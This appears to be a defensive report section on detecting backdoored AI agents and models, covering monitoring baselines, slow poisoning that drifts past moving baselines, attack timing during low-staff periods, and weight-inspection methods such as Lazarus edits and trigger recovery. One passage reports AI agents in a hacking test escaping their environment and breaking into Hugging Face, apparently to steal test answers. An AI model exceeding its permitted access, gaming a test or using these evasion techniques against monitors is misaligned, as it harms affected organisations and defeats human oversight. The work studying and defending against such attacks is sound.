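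Slicing by customer fails if the ten cases come from ten different customers. The defender could then slice by tool, language, time of day or a combination of these. If the log records 20 attributes with ten possible values each, combining three attributes at a time gives 1.14 million slices. A computer can check them all, and raising the alarm threshold somewhat again keeps chance false alarms rare.

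This search can find a trigger only if the recorded attributes describe it reasonably well. A log that records only the customer, tool and time of each request won't isolate a trigger that depends on a phrase or on the subject of an email. Real requests also aren't independent, so a customer who submits the same faulty form ten times in an afternoon produces the same statistical pattern as the backdoor, and somebody has to look at the requests to tell them apart. The search also doesn't help if the check never flags the payload, for instance because the payload is a subtle flaw in otherwise normal code.

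Separate baselines for different kinds of work can reduce false alarms. *MI9* (2025), a framework for supervising agents, compares an agent's behaviour with a baseline for its current goal, so an agent that moves from research to booking travel doesn't set off an alarm merely by using different tools.

### When a date changes everything at once

Detecting a date trigger that affects most requests doesn't require a sensitive test. The agent that Pallakonda and colleagues built rarely requested the malicious command before its trigger year and almost always did during it. At 100,000 user requests a day, counting these commands would give overwhelming evidence of the change within the first minute of the trigger year, after about 70 user requests. Monitoring only the user requests would not reveal the change.

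The evidence that the decision rule has changed is the harm the agent causes. If the monitor runs once an hour, the agent has already made about 4,000 malicious requests by the first check, and it makes more before somebody responds to the alarm. Whether the defender can undo the damage depends on what the agent did in that time. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* calls an operation irreversible if, when recovery begins, the agent has no way to restore the earlier state. The defender may be able to restore a deleted file from a backup, but can't undo the disclosure of a password to an attacker.

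Monitoring the full range of an agent's actions can give an earlier warning, though probably not of this kind of trigger. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026) compares two monitors of simulated agents, both set to a false positive rate of at most 5%. One counted prohibited actions, and the other compared the whole mix of actions with the expected mix. The broader monitor gave a warning a median of 65 steps before a violation, compared with 12 steps for the counter. But the researchers designed the drift in behaviour so that the mix of harmless actions changed first. Neither monitor could give advance warning about an agent that behaves normally until midnight.

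Sending the system a fixed set of test requests every day can reveal a change before users encounter it. *AI Assurance* recommends such continuous testing as the only reliable defence against drift. Because the requests stay the same, any lasting change in the answers must come from the system. If the tests run just after midnight and the system uses the real date, they may reveal a date trigger before most users start work. They won't reveal a trigger that depends on a rare phrase missing from the test requests.

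Agents also vary from run to run, which limits how small a change such tests can detect. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes that an agent's success rate can differ substantially when it repeats the same tasks. If an agent passes each of 100 tasks 80% of the time, the number of passes has a standard deviation of four. An alarm set at three standard deviations below the mean would then go off only if the agent passed 68 tasks or fewer, down from an average of 80.

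### Baselines that absorb a slow change

All these comparisons need a baseline, and a sensible baseline for an agent may have to change as teams add tools, replace models and revise instructions, and as the agent's memory grows. *Mining the Self-Rewriting System* (2026) points out that research on concept drift usually treats change as mostly external, while in these systems several internal parts may change together. Agents may also drift without anyone intending it. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026) cites a simulation of 847 workflows in which drift began after a median of 73 interactions, although a simulation can't establish how quickly real agents drift.

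Many monitors therefore use a moving baseline, such as the average of the previous 30 days. Suppose the expected daily count of flagged requests starts at 1,000 and rises by one each day. The 30-day average trails it by at most about 15 requests, or half a standard deviation. A three-sigma alarm sounds about twice a year instead of once every two years, and whoever investigates finds a count only slightly above the recent average. After a year, the check flags an average of 365 more requests a day than at the start. With a fixed baseline of 1,000, the expected count would have reached the alarm level after about three months.

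Attackers can exploit this. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) studied a detector that learned the normal pattern of traffic on a large computer network and reported deviations from it. The attacker added extra traffic while the detector was learning, so that the detector would later miss an attack meant to overwhelm part of the network. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011), an account by members of the same team, reports that a modest amount of extra traffic in a single week raised the share of missed attacks from about 4% to 28%.

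Another test used a gradual version of the attack, called Boiling Frog. The detector retrained every week on the previous week's traffic, after removing anything it had recognised as abnormal. The attacker began with very little extra traffic and added more each week. Each new model accepted slightly more of it as normal, so the cleaning step removed too little to stop the attack. Faster increases defeated the detector within a few weeks, while slower ones took longer but were harder to notice.

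A moving baseline can also hide a sudden change if nobody acts on it quickly. If a backdoor starts adding 500 flagged requests a day, the alarm rate rises immediately. After 30 days, the baseline consists entirely of days with the backdoor active, so the alarm rate returns to normal even though the payload continues. A drop in alarms without any intervention is therefore no evidence that the problem has gone away.

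### Fixed and moving baselines for AI agents

In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) tested both kinds of baseline on groups of AI agents that learn from one another. In the basic simulation, five agents asked each other questions and stored the answers in memory. The correct answers to ten of the 50 questions changed over time. The monitor compared the agents' answers over time and reduced the differences to a single number for each step.

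With a fixed baseline, the monitor raised repeated false alarms because the agents were learning new answers, as they should. A moving baseline, calculated from the last 200 steps, mostly avoided this. The researchers then made one agent start giving a planted answer. When the agent changed quickly, the monitor raised an alarm. When the change took much longer, the baseline shifted along with it, and the measurements stayed mostly within the normal range. The slow attack also did more lasting damage to the other agents' accuracy. In the fast attack, their accuracy fell sharply but then partly recovered.

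Helm and colleagues also proved, under several assumptions, that for any moving baseline of this kind, a slow enough attack barely raises the alarm rate above normal. The attack needs enough compromised agents and can shift the system only by a limited amount. One assumption is that normal measurements don't drift. The researchers concede that this is false even in their own simulations, but they expect the result to hold under weaker assumptions.

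The largest simulations had 100,000 agents and used a simple program in place of the language model. In one setting, 100 compromised agents got the planted answer into the memories of 57% of the others, and the monitor raised fewer alarms than in matching runs without an attack. The outcome depended heavily on the setting. Ten compromised agents among 100,000 never reached more than 11% of the others. With a smaller set of questions, a single compromised agent reached all the others, but in groups of 1,000 or more the attack raised the alarm rate by 40% to 80%.

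A cumulative-sum test has the same problem if its baseline also moves, because the baseline absorbs the deviations before they can add up. With a fixed baseline, the deviations add up, but so do all the changes from legitimate learning, which eventually trigger a false alarm. Helm and colleagues suggest running a cumulative-sum test alongside an ordinary alarm, since an attack slow enough to escape one might not escape the other. They suspect that no monitor can both tolerate all legitimate learning and detect every slow attack, but haven't proved it.

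A lower alarm threshold limits how far an attacker can shift a baseline unnoticed. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020) reports that lowering the threshold reduced gradual poisoning, but that lowering it too far produces false positives. The method of setting the threshold also affects false positives. In a simulation in *Recursive Governance* (2026), the monitor flagged all seven drifting agents and none of the ten healthy ones, but a different calibration method would have flagged three of the healthy agents.

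For most organisations, it seems sensible to keep a fixed baseline from the last reviewed version and a moving one to detect sudden changes. A person should approve each new fixed baseline after checking why behaviour has changed. *MI9* automates part of this decision by adopting a new baseline only when a change of goal comes with a consistent pattern of behaviour. The review takes time, and if the reviewer approves every update without reading it, the fixed baseline effectively becomes a moving one.

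## Attacks at night, at weekends and on holidays

An alarm doesn't limit the damage until a person or a program acts on it, and most organisations have fewer people available to respond at night, at weekends and on holidays. Automatic detectors work equally well at any hour, so having fewer staff mostly lengthens the time from alarm to response, though it also makes it less likely that anybody notices the alarm.

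### What a slow response costs

Suppose an agent starts taking 60 harmful actions an hour at 02:00 on a Saturday, and the monitor raises an alarm immediately. The number of harmful actions is then 60 multiplied by the response time in hours.

| When somebody stops the agent | Response time | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| 02:15 on Saturday | 15 minutes | 15 |
| 10:00 on Saturday | 8 hours | 480 |
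| 10:00 on Monday | 56 hours | 3,360 |

The detector performs equally well in all three cases. A company could spend a year improving it and still respond 56 hours late because nobody was on call.

The chance of missing an alarm matters even more than these figures suggest. Suppose the engineer on call normally stops the agent within 15 minutes, but has a 10% chance of sleeping through the alarm, in which case nobody looks until Monday. The expected number of harmful actions is then

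$$
0.9 \times 15 + 0.1 \times 3{,}360 \approx 350
$$

Almost all of the average number of actions comes from the chance of a missed alarm. If the engineer responded in five minutes instead of 15, the average would fall by only nine. Halving the chance of a missed alarm, perhaps by calling a second person when the first doesn't answer, would lower it by about 167. On a Tuesday morning, if a colleague would find the problem within two hours even after a missed alarm, the average would be only about 26.

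These calculations hold only if the agent never runs out of things to damage. If it can reach only 400 files and deletes one a minute, it finishes at 08:40 on Saturday. A response at 02:15 saves 385 of the files, but a response at 10:00 on Saturday saves none, the same as a response on Monday. If the payload sends a single password to the attacker, even the fastest engineer is too late. Low vigilance therefore helps an attacker most when the damage takes hours to complete.

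### When ransomware attackers strike

The best evidence on timing comes from ransomware, malicious software that encrypts an organisation's files so that the attacker can demand payment. The attacker often gets into the network days before encrypting the files, and can choose when to do it.

In *Ransomware Awareness for Holidays and Weekends* (2021), the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said that they had seen more high-impact ransomware attacks on holidays and weekends. They published it shortly before the Labor Day weekend, but had no specific intelligence about an attack on that holiday. That November, CISA's *Reminder for Critical Infrastructure to Stay Vigilant Against Threats During Holidays* (2021) asked organisations to identify security staff who could be called in at weekends and on holidays.

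More recent figures come from Sophos, which sells security software, round-the-clock monitoring and help after an attack. *Nowhere, man* (2026) analyses 661 cases that the company's teams handled between November 2024 and October 2025, 84% of them at organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees. Attackers launched 88% of the ransomware outside business hours in the victims' local time.

Most of the week falls outside business hours, which Sophos describes as 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. from Monday to Friday, or 50 of the week's 168 hours. Attackers who chose their times at random would therefore strike outside business hours 70% of the time. The number of attacks per hour is a fairer measure than the share of attacks, and it was about three times as high outside business hours as within them.

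Sophos found that ransomware attacks were spread almost evenly over the week, with slightly more on Thursdays and Fridays, so attacks were concentrated at night but not at weekends. In a larger set of 321 attacks of several kinds since January 2023, 37% began between 11 p.m. and 3 a.m., a period that makes up 17% of the day.

Some of this pattern may reflect differences in time zones rather than the victims' staffing. An attacker several time zones away could work ordinary office hours and still strike in the middle of the victim's night. The data also covers only cases that Sophos handled, which may differ from attacks that other companies handled or that nobody reported.

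In a survey for Semperis, which sells protection for the systems that manage employees' accounts and passwords, 52% of respondents who had been targets of ransomware said the attack came at a weekend or on a holiday (Semperis, 2025). The survey covered 1,500 IT and security staff, according to IAPP, an association for privacy professionals. Weekends and public holidays make up roughly 30% of the year, so 52% is well above chance and hard to reconcile with the even spread that Sophos reported.

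Sophos's figures seem the better guide to timing because investigators reconstructed them from individual incidents, while the survey relies on people's memories. A respondent whose weekend was ruined by an attack that began on Thursday night might easily remember it as a weekend attack. ROI-NJ's *Semperis study* (2025) misstates the survey's result by reporting that 52% of all the organisations surveyed were targets at those times.

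The survey is more useful on staffing, which the respondents know at first hand. According to ROI-NJ, 78% of companies cut the staff of their security operations centre, the team that watches for attacks, by at least half at weekends and on holidays, and 6% left it unstaffed. IAPP reports that the main reason was employees' work-life balance. Semperis also found that ransomware groups step up their attacks during mergers, stock market listings and layoffs, so a period of low vigilance need not fall on a weekend or holiday.

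Evidence can also be lost when the response is late. Sophos often found logs missing, and some firewalls kept them for only seven days, or 24 hours, by default. With 24-hour retention, an investigator who arrived at 10:00 on Monday in the example would find no logs from before 10:00 on Sunday, so the first 32 hours would be missing. If the trigger appeared only once, at the start, the investigator might never learn what it was.

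### Lapses of attention during working hours

Even when an office is full, people may not be paying attention. During the Second World War, radar operators missed submarines that were visible on their screens, and the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Mackworth had people spend two hours watching a pointer move round a blank dial in small, regular steps, and press a key when it occasionally made a double step. They began to miss noticeably more of the double steps after only half an hour.

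Someone who reviews an agent's actions all afternoon has a job similar to that of Mackworth's subjects, because nearly everything they see is harmless and the exceptions are rare and easy to overlook. Unlike those subjects, a reviewer can take a break or go back to an earlier entry, but the 400th log entry of the day may still get less attention than the fourth.

People also watch less carefully when a machine normally gets things right. In their research review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) found that people are most likely to miss a machine's failures when other tasks compete for their attention. Both experts and beginners do this, and practice alone doesn't prevent it. People also sometimes follow a machine's wrong advice despite having evidence against it.

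This matters particularly for delayed attacks, because the agent can build up a good record while the attack is dormant. If the agent has worked properly for six months before the payload activates, its users will be much less suspicious and check its work less than they would have on the first day.

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users of the coding agent Claude Code let it act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They may be watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong, instead of approving each step. That works for a mistake that unfolds slowly, but is less useful against a single command that finishes in a second.

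Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approve 93% of permission requests. This doesn't prove that they approve without reading, because a perfectly careful user would also approve 93% of requests if 93% were sensible. To measure carelessness, researchers would have to mix in requests that a careful user ought to refuse and count how many are approved. Still, a programmer who receives 200 requests a day and spends 15 seconds on each loses 50 minutes, and would obviously be tempted to click faster.

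### How much agents can do in a weekend

The example's rate of 60 actions an hour is modest for AI agents. The best public evidence of their speed is the intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026, which was not a delayed attack. During an OpenAI test of its models' hacking skills, agents running on the models escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to steal the answers to the test.

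Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's summary, which covers about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July. That is about 163 an hour, or one every 22 seconds for four and a half days. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) breaks the total down by date:

| Date | Actions |
|---|---|
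| Thursday 9 July | 3,779 |
| Friday 10 July | 1,135 |
| Saturday 11 July | 7,677 |
| Sunday 12 July | 3,892 |
| Monday 13 July, until 14:14 UTC | 1,130 |

About two-thirds of the actions fell on the weekend, though there is no sign that anyone planned this. At Saturday's average of 320 actions an hour, the 3,360 actions in the example would take ten and a half hours, rather than lasting from early Saturday to Monday morning. As agents get faster, attackers have less need of a long weekend, because an ordinary weeknight is long enough.

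These figures describe the combined activity of many agents. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, found that roughly 700 agents had worked together. Hugging Face said that most of the actions failed (Fortune, 2026), so the number of actions doesn't show how many caused harm.

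Hugging Face detected the intrusion only after the intruder's weekend activity was well under way, if not finished. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, says that the intruder moved through several internal systems over a weekend and that the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week", but doesn't give the hour. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* dates the company's decision to cut off access to Monday 13 July, about two and a half days after the agents first got into its systems.

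Secondary accounts differ on what went wrong. noze writes that several security tools produced warnings but nothing connected them during the attack. *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)* (Hatagale, 2026) says that the company's software did connect them, but didn't rate the alert as serious enough to call the staff on duty. Hugging Face's disclosure says the connected warnings revealed the intrusion, which fits Hatagale's version better, although the connection may have come late. Both accounts agree that the alert's severity was too low. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches a responder within minutes "any day of the week", which suggests that the weekend made things worse.

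Having staff on duty isn't enough if they misjudge the alarm. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes an earlier alert on 27 June, also a Saturday. The staff on call responded promptly and correctly traced it to agents in a hacking test, but advised that there was no need to stop the test, and the agents carried on.

### When a quiet night helps the defender

Night also has a disadvantage for an attacker, because there is less normal activity to hide in. Suppose a company's agents average 1,000 actions an hour during the day and 20 an hour at night. If the actions are independent, the hourly count has a standard deviation of about 32 during the day and 4.5 at night. An extra 60 actions an hour is less than two standard deviations above the daytime average, which hardly anyone would investigate, but more than 13 above the nighttime average.

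A monitor needs a separate baseline for the night to detect unusual activity at that time. If it uses one alarm level for the whole day, set just above the usual daytime count, a night-time rise from 20 actions to 80 would go unnoticed when 80 is normal during the day. Scheduled jobs make the night baseline harder to set, because many companies run backups and large batches of agent work overnight. A company with offices on three continents may have no quiet period at all.

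The best time to attack therefore depends on the payload. An attacker who wants to delete everything will be noticed eventually and mainly needs the response to be slow. One who wants to copy a few documents every day unnoticed may do better during business hours. Sophos's figures fit this to some extent. Attackers stole data outside business hours in 79% of cases, an hourly rate about 1.6 times that during business hours, compared with about three times for ransomware. But data theft was often one step in a ransomware attack, so the two figures aren't independent.

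Automated monitors have a clear advantage here because they run continuously and without fatigue. But if a monitor can only send alerts, somebody still has to read them. For a faster response at 02:00 on a Saturday, the monitor needs permission to stop the agent itself, or the harness has to hold risky actions until staff are present. The company then has to accept that a false alarm will sometimes stop useful work for the rest of the night.

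### Whether anyone has timed an AI backdoor this way

There appears to be no documented case of an AI backdoor timed to a night, a weekend or a holiday. Matsuoka found no confirmed learned backdoor in any released model, so there are no cases from which to infer attackers' preferences. The laboratory experiments used whole years as date triggers. Atta, Bhatt and colleagues describe the risk of delayed attacks in periods of low vigilance, not an actual incident.

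Ordinary software offers only weak precedents. The logic bomb at Fannie Mae was set for a Saturday. One of the two trigger dates in the malicious NuGet database packages is a Sunday, but the other is a Wednesday. Those payloads also keep running after the trigger date, so the day they start hardly matters.

Someone who plants a rule in a public model doesn't know who will use it, in which country or with what staff. A rule set for 25 December would reach many empty offices in Europe and few in Japan, where it is a normal working day. An insider like the contractor at Fannie Mae knows the staffing much better. If an agent has access to the company's calendar, a hidden rule could use the same information, including absences no outsider could have predicted.

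The threat is inferred from three findings: attackers who can choose their time favour the night, date triggers work in the laboratory, and many security teams run at half strength or less when the office is closed. These findings justify including nights, weekends and holidays in testing, and the simple cases take little effort to cover. A tester who can control the date and time that an agent sees needs only 168 settings per kind of task to try every hour of the week, plus a few dozen for public holidays.

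## Inspecting a model's weights for hidden changes

A hidden rule is present in a model's weights even when its trigger is absent, so a defender who has the complete weights file can look for the rule without guessing the trigger or waiting for the trigger date. The numbers in the file are unreadable on their own, but a change to them may be easy to see if the defender has something to compare them with.

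### Subtracting the original weights

The defender is in the best position with a trusted copy of the original model. Both files contain the same grids of numbers, called matrices, so a program can subtract one from the other:

$$
\Delta W = W_{\text{suspect}} - W_{\text{original}}
$$

If every difference between the suspect model's weights and the original's is zero, the suspect's weights contain no rule that the original's lacked. Comparing checksums is a faster way to confirm that the weights are identical. Testing the model's behaviour can't rule out an added rule as conclusively.

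If two files are supposed to be identical, a single nonzero difference between their weights also proves that one has been changed. Tanveer planted a backdoor in Phi-2, a model with 2.78 billion weights, by changing about 0.0002% of them. On eight ordinary prompts, the altered model's top prediction for the next word matched the original's at every position Tanveer measured. Subtracting the original weights from the altered ones would still leave roughly 5,600 nonzero differences.

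The comparison is harder when the suspect model is supposed to differ from the original, for example because somebody has fine-tuned the original for legal work. Almost every weight may then have changed, so the defender has to look at the pattern of changes. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights broadly, while planting a rule in a few neurons tends to make large changes to a few weight vectors. A weight vector is one row or column of a matrix, such as the numbers that determine what a single neuron reacts to. Pogorelec reports that Microsoft's security team advises companies to compare a checkpoint with the model it supposedly came from, both before they start using it and whenever it changes.

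The following made-up example has a layer of 10,000 weight vectors, each with an original length of 1. The table gives the length of the change to each vector.

| Weight vector | Ordinary fine-tuning | Planted edit | Fine-tuning and edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No. 1 | 0.011 | 0 | 0.011 |
| No. 2 | 0.009 | 0 | 0.009 |
| No. 3 | 0.010 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| No. 4 | 0.012 | 0 | 0.012 |
| The other 9,996 | About 0.01 each | 0, except six at 0.40 | About 0.01 each, except six at 0.40 |
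| Overall size of the change | 1.00 | 1.06 | 1.46 |

The overall size of the change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes, is nearly the same for ordinary fine-tuning and for the edit, so a defender would learn little from it alone. But the edit changes seven vectors about 40 times as much as fine-tuning changes a typical vector, and those seven still stand out when the model has been both fine-tuned and edited.

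Outliers among the weight changes are a sign of direct editing, but some backdoors may not produce them. When an attacker poisons the training data, as in the sleeper-agent experiments, ordinary training changes the weights. The hidden rule may then be spread across many small changes, like everything else the model learned.

### Lazarus and the need for the original

Microsoft's Lazarus technique directly edits fewer than ten dormant neurons, which have almost no effect on the model's normal predictions. Zeng, Severi and colleagues describe it in *Lazare, veni foras* (2026). Their opening example is an agent that does well in every relevant evaluation but gives an attacker control of the machine once the date 1 January 2027 appears in the terminal.

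Researchers changed seven of more than 12,000 neurons in one layer of Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a model for command-line work. The model then predicted the payload in at least 98.8% of triggered test cases and in none of the harmless ones. In the larger Qwen3.6-27B, changing six neurons gave attack success rates of 51% and 83.7% in two versions of the experiment. The researchers measured predictions in recorded sessions and did not let the altered models act freely, so the rates for complete attacks might differ.

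Microsoft had seen no attackers using Lazarus. The attack requires the ability to change a model's stored weights, which an attacker could gain through a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system. A company's own models are therefore exposed as well as those it downloads. The attack may require less expertise than it seems to, because an AI coding agent came up with the central idea in February 2026.

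Reliable detection requires the original weights, as the researchers warned, and in their experiments defenders were less accurate without them. Two language models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each audited 114 edited checkpoints and 103 unedited public ones. Each had up to two hours per checkpoint to examine its weights and run it, without the original weights or any hint about the trigger.

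| Auditor and checkpoints | Judged edited | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, 114 edited | 83 | 0 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra, 103 unedited | 1 | 0 | 102 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 114 edited | 64 | 47 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 103 unedited | 2 | 96 | 5 |

Both models rarely accused a clean checkpoint. But Astra never called any checkpoint clean, and Opus called 47 of the edited ones clean.

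Zeng and colleagues also built an automatic detector that looks for neurons whose weights are unusually large or small, or point in suspicious directions. It caught 32 of 35 edited checkpoints (91.4%) and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones (9.7%), with an AUROC of 0.98. With so few clean checkpoints, the true false positive rate could be between about 2% and 26%.

Even a 9.7% false-alarm rate would be a serious problem for a site that hosts many models. If 10 of 10,000 checkpoints were edited, the detector would catch about nine of them and also flag about 970 clean ones. A company that checks three models a year could tolerate that rate, since it would see a false alarm about every three years. The detector's test covered only Lazarus edits to three base models, so its accuracy on other kinds of edits is unknown.

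### What makes an original trustworthy

Subtraction finds only changes made between two versions of a model. If the backdoor was already in the version that the defender trusts, the difference is zero and the result is falsely reassuring. For example, if an attacker poisoned the web text that a developer uses for pretraining, every official copy would contain the same hidden rule, and there would be no clean version to compare it with.

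A defender also has to know that the supposed original came from the developer. A matching checksum doesn't prove this, because an attacker who publishes a malicious file can publish its checksum too. Zeng and colleagues recommend a signed manifest that records where a model came from, which earlier versions it was built on and how it has been fine-tuned since. The digital signature lets the recipient confirm who signed the manifest and detect later changes. It can't establish that the signer's model was safe, and someone still has to check the file again after it arrives, because an attacker might alter it in storage.

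Customers who use a model only through its maker's servers never receive the weights, so they can't compare them with a trusted original. People who download compressed copies do receive weights, but compression rounds the numbers, so almost all of them differ slightly from the original. Defenders might get around this by compressing the trusted original with the same settings and comparing the two compressed versions.

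### Recovering a trigger from the change

When fine-tuning has changed almost all of a model's weights, the defender needs a way to find out what the change does. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for the trigger, reasoning that a model trained to react to a particular word must have changed unusually strongly in the parts that process that word.

The method needs the suspect, the base model and about six harmless fine-tunes of the same base. It never runs the suspect. For every *token* in the vocabulary (a word or piece of a word), it computes how strongly the change in the early layers acts on that token, and then compares the result with the harmless fine-tunes:

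$$
\sigma(k) = \lVert \Delta W\, x_k \rVert, \qquad z(k) = \frac{\sigma(k) - \mu(k)}{s(k)}
$$

Here $x_k$ is the layer's input for token *k*, measured in the trusted base model. The double bars mean the length of a vector, and $\mu(k)$ and $s(k)$ are the average and standard deviation of the same measurement across the harmless fine-tunes. The full method averages over several matrices at each place in the network and keeps each token's best score.

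Comparing the suspect model with harmless fine-tunes matters because fine-tuning affects some tokens strongly whatever its purpose. Suppose a comma scores 9.0 in the suspect model but averages 8.8 in the harmless fine-tunes, with a standard deviation of 0.4, giving it a *z* of 0.5. The word "ledger" scores 5.0 but averages 2.0 in the harmless fine-tunes, with a standard deviation of 0.5, so its *z* is 6 and it goes to the top of the list. In a test on three backdoors, Khilar recovered all three triggers with this comparison and none without it.

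Khilar fixed the procedure in advance and then tried it on new backdoors, which made a model agree with a user's wrong answer whenever a certain phrase appeared. In 14 of 14 ordinary cases, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger phrase. One of the two models had a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, so luck can't explain this result. A defender who gets one word of the phrase still has to find the rest and confirm that the full phrase changes the model's behaviour.

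The method can miss date triggers. It keeps only candidates made of at least three letters, because punctuation and fragments would otherwise crowd the top of the list. Khilar acknowledges that this hides any trigger made only of digits. A rule that reacts to "2027" would never appear in the output, although one that reacts to "January" might. Nobody has measured how many false leads the list would contain if it included numbers.

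The method failed when the attacker knew how it worked. Khilar built two kinds of informed attack, and the number of triggers recovered fell to 0 of 16 for one and 0 of 2 for the other. In the two cases of the second attack, the backdoor still worked every time and the model's normal accuracy was unchanged. The weights still contained evidence of the trigger, which would have appeared in a longer list of candidates. Khilar did not measure how often a longer list would make clean models look suspicious.

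The method also finds a trace of the trigger, not the mechanism that makes the backdoor work. When Khilar restored all the weights the method had examined to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. In another model, the method ranked the trigger first even though the attacker's precautions had accidentally destroyed the backdoor. A defender can't conclude from the trace alone that a backdoor works, or repair the model by undoing the changes that revealed it.

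### A language model that reads a summary of the change

Khilar's method can reveal the trigger but not what it does. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, looked for the payload instead. Whenever a secret phrase appeared in the prompt, the test backdoor made a coding model write programs that sent their web requests to the wrong address.

A script subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and works out which tokens the change promotes most. It writes the results in two tables on a single page, with counts of how many harmless fine-tunes show the same effect. GPT-6 Astra then reads the page, six example tasks and a short description of what the fine-tuning was meant to do. It doesn't see the weights or run the model.

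The brief is needed because a planted change can look identical to a requested one. For example, a company might ask its supplier to move all its software to a new web address, and the fine-tuned model would then write different addresses, as requested. Subtraction can reveal this change but can't show whether the customer requested it.

Astra flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and correctly described the change in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean models (2.2%). When the brief allowed the new address, it flagged only one of the 47. Its verdicts depended on the rows of the page that showed the change. It flagged none of the backdoored models when Bulut removed those rows, but 41 when Bulut removed the same number of other rows.

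Most of the method's success comes from preparing the page, however. A short script that looked for unfamiliar words in web addresses caught 40 of the 47 backdoors, as many as the language model did, though it flagged 26 clean models and the language model flagged only seven. On the study's main measure of accuracy, Bulut could not show that the language model was better than the script. Running the two models on the example tasks and comparing their outputs found 46 of the 47 backdoors, slightly more than reading the weights did.

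Bulut designed the page around one kind of backdoor, and the results were much worse for others. Astra flagged 6 of 15 models that sent an extra request and none of the 12 that changed a single character of the address. It caught 2 of 16 models that had learned new kinds of harmful rules generated by another language model. It also caught none of the 48 backdoored LoRA adapters. One of the page's two tables was empty for these adapters because they don't change the part of the model that the table describes.

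In Bulut's earlier experiments, a language model with direct access to the weights received pairs of fine-tuned models, one backdoored and one clean, and picked the backdoored one in all 17 pairs. When it judged the models one at a time, it flagged only 2 of the 17 backdoored models. Defenders rarely have a clean counterpart to a suspect model, so the lower figure is more realistic for this approach.

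Bulut did not test an attacker who knew about the page. Because the page comes from weights the attacker controls, such an attacker might be able to hide the evidence and also influence the verdict of the language model that reads the page. That influence is also untested.

### Translating changes into words

*Model diffing* means finding out what differs between two models. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compares several such methods on the same backdoors in a model with four billion weights. Some of the methods compare the models' outputs or internal activity on ordinary text, but the best one compares only their weights.

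One method subtracts a trusted base model's weights from the inspected model's weights in each layer and finds the directions that account for most of the change. It then estimates how a push in each direction would affect the model's final output and ranks the whole vocabulary by that effect. This estimate is called a lens, and fitting it requires running the base model on ordinary text. If the method works, a backdoor that makes the model bring up whales should put "whale" near the top of the list.

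The researchers used five backdoors. Two reacted to a subject, such as classical music, instead of a trigger phrase. One of the five was trained in two different ways, making six models in total, and each model also had a version designed to evade the methods that compare outputs. In 11 of these 12 settings, the best weight method listed a word that hinted at the backdoor among its first ten.

The method would be less useful in practice than that result suggests, because the researchers had to know which words to look for in order to score a list, and a real defender doesn't. Petrowitsch and colleagues describe the score as a way to compare methods, not as a detector. Someone who reads "whale" among words like "the" and "for" may well notice it, but many harmful rules have no such conspicuous word. For one backdoor, which made the model comply with dangerous requests, the best clues were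 words associated with refusing, such as "sorry" and "illegal".

Those clues were ambiguous. For every backdoor, the team trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. When they trained the dangerous-requests backdoor as an adapter, refusal words ranked just as high in the control. A separate method for finding triggers also ranked the trigger as high in the controls as in the backdoored models. It found what the model had learned to detect, whether or not the model responded harmfully. Without the controls, both results would have looked like successful detections.

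An attacker who planned for weight comparisons could hide a backdoor from all the weight methods tested. Methods that compare outputs or internal activity still worked against that attack, but they failed against a different one that barely affected the best weight method. It therefore makes sense to use both kinds of comparison, though the study doesn't establish that they would catch an attacker who combined the two evasion techniques.

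### Model size and informed attackers

The methods differ considerably in what they require and how far anyone has tested them.

| Method | What it needs besides the suspect | Largest model tested | Against an attacker who knew the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit by a language model (Zeng and colleagues) | Nothing | 31 billion weights | Tested only on ordinary Lazarus edits |
| Neuron detector (Zeng and colleagues) | Edited and clean checkpoints to learn from | 31 billion | Tested only on ordinary Lazarus edits |
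| Trigger recovery (Khilar) | The base model and about six clean fine-tunes | 0.5 billion | 0 of 16 and 0 of 2 triggers recovered |
| One-page summary (Bulut) | The base model, dozens of clean fine-tunes and a brief | 1 billion | Not tested |
| Weight comparison with a lens (Petrowitsch and colleagues) | The base model | 4 billion | The attack hid the backdoor |

Bulut's test on models with one billion weights was only a first check, covering nine backdoored models and 27 clean ones. The language model classified all 36 correctly. The planted change stood out about twice as clearly as in the smaller model, so larger models don't always make detection harder.

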